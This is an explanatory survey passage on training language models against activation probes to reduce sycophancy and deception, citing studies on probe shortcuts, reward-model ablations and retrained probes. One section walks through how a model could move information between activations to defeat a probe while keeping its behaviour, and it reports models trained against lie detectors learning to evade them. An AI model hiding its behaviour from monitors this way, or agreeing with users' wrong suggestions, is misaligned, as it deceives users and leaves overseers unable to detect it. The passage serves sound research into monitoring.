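Deleting the probe's direction from a reward model gives mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tried this with five reward models on four sets of questions. It measured how often a user's wrong suggestion made a reward model err on a question it otherwise got right. This rate fell significantly in 12 of the 20 combinations, in one case from 36.5% to 16.0%, but in another combination it rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. The direction separated agreement with the user from disagreement, a distinction that a reward model may legitimately need.

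A probe meant to find a shortcut can itself learn one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses probes meant to detect whether a language model's answer is true. If researchers train such a probe only on examples where the model is supposed to be truthful, the true answer is always also the answer the task calls for. The probe may then detect either one, and, as with other shortcuts at 100% prevalence, researchers cannot tell from the training data which one it detects.

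### How a model can satisfy a probe without changing its behaviour

Suppose a layer has two activations, and the first is high whenever the model is about to agree with the user. A probe reads the first activation, and training penalises the probe's score. The model can reduce the first activation to zero and move the same information to the second, where the next layer can learn to read it. The probe's score is then zero, but the model's answers have not changed. Dreyer and colleagues froze the earlier layers to prevent this. Concept ablation fine-tuning has a similar weakness if the shortcut can move to a direction that the method does not delete.

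Whether models learn to evade a detector seems to depend on the details of training. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reviews the evidence. Cundy and Gleave found that training with a lie detector could produce either honesty or evasion, depending on the set-up. Gupta and Jenner found that models trained by reinforcement learning could evade standard linear probes, but that other probe designs resisted evasion.

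One possible defence is to retrain the probe as the model changes, so that it can detect the information in its new location. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares fixed probes with continually updated ones. It evaluates both the behaviour and whether the unwanted property is still detectable afterwards, because a low score from the original probe could mean either that the behaviour has gone or that the probe can no longer detect it.

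Activation training can detect more of a cue's effects than training on a single score, because it compares every activation at every layer. But it compares them only at the end of the prompt. The model can still draw on the cue's tokens directly as it writes each word of the answer, so it could match the clean activations almost perfectly there and still use the cue in its answer. This matters most for long answers, which the multiple-choice sycophancy tests by Irpan et al. and Gupta et al. did not cover.
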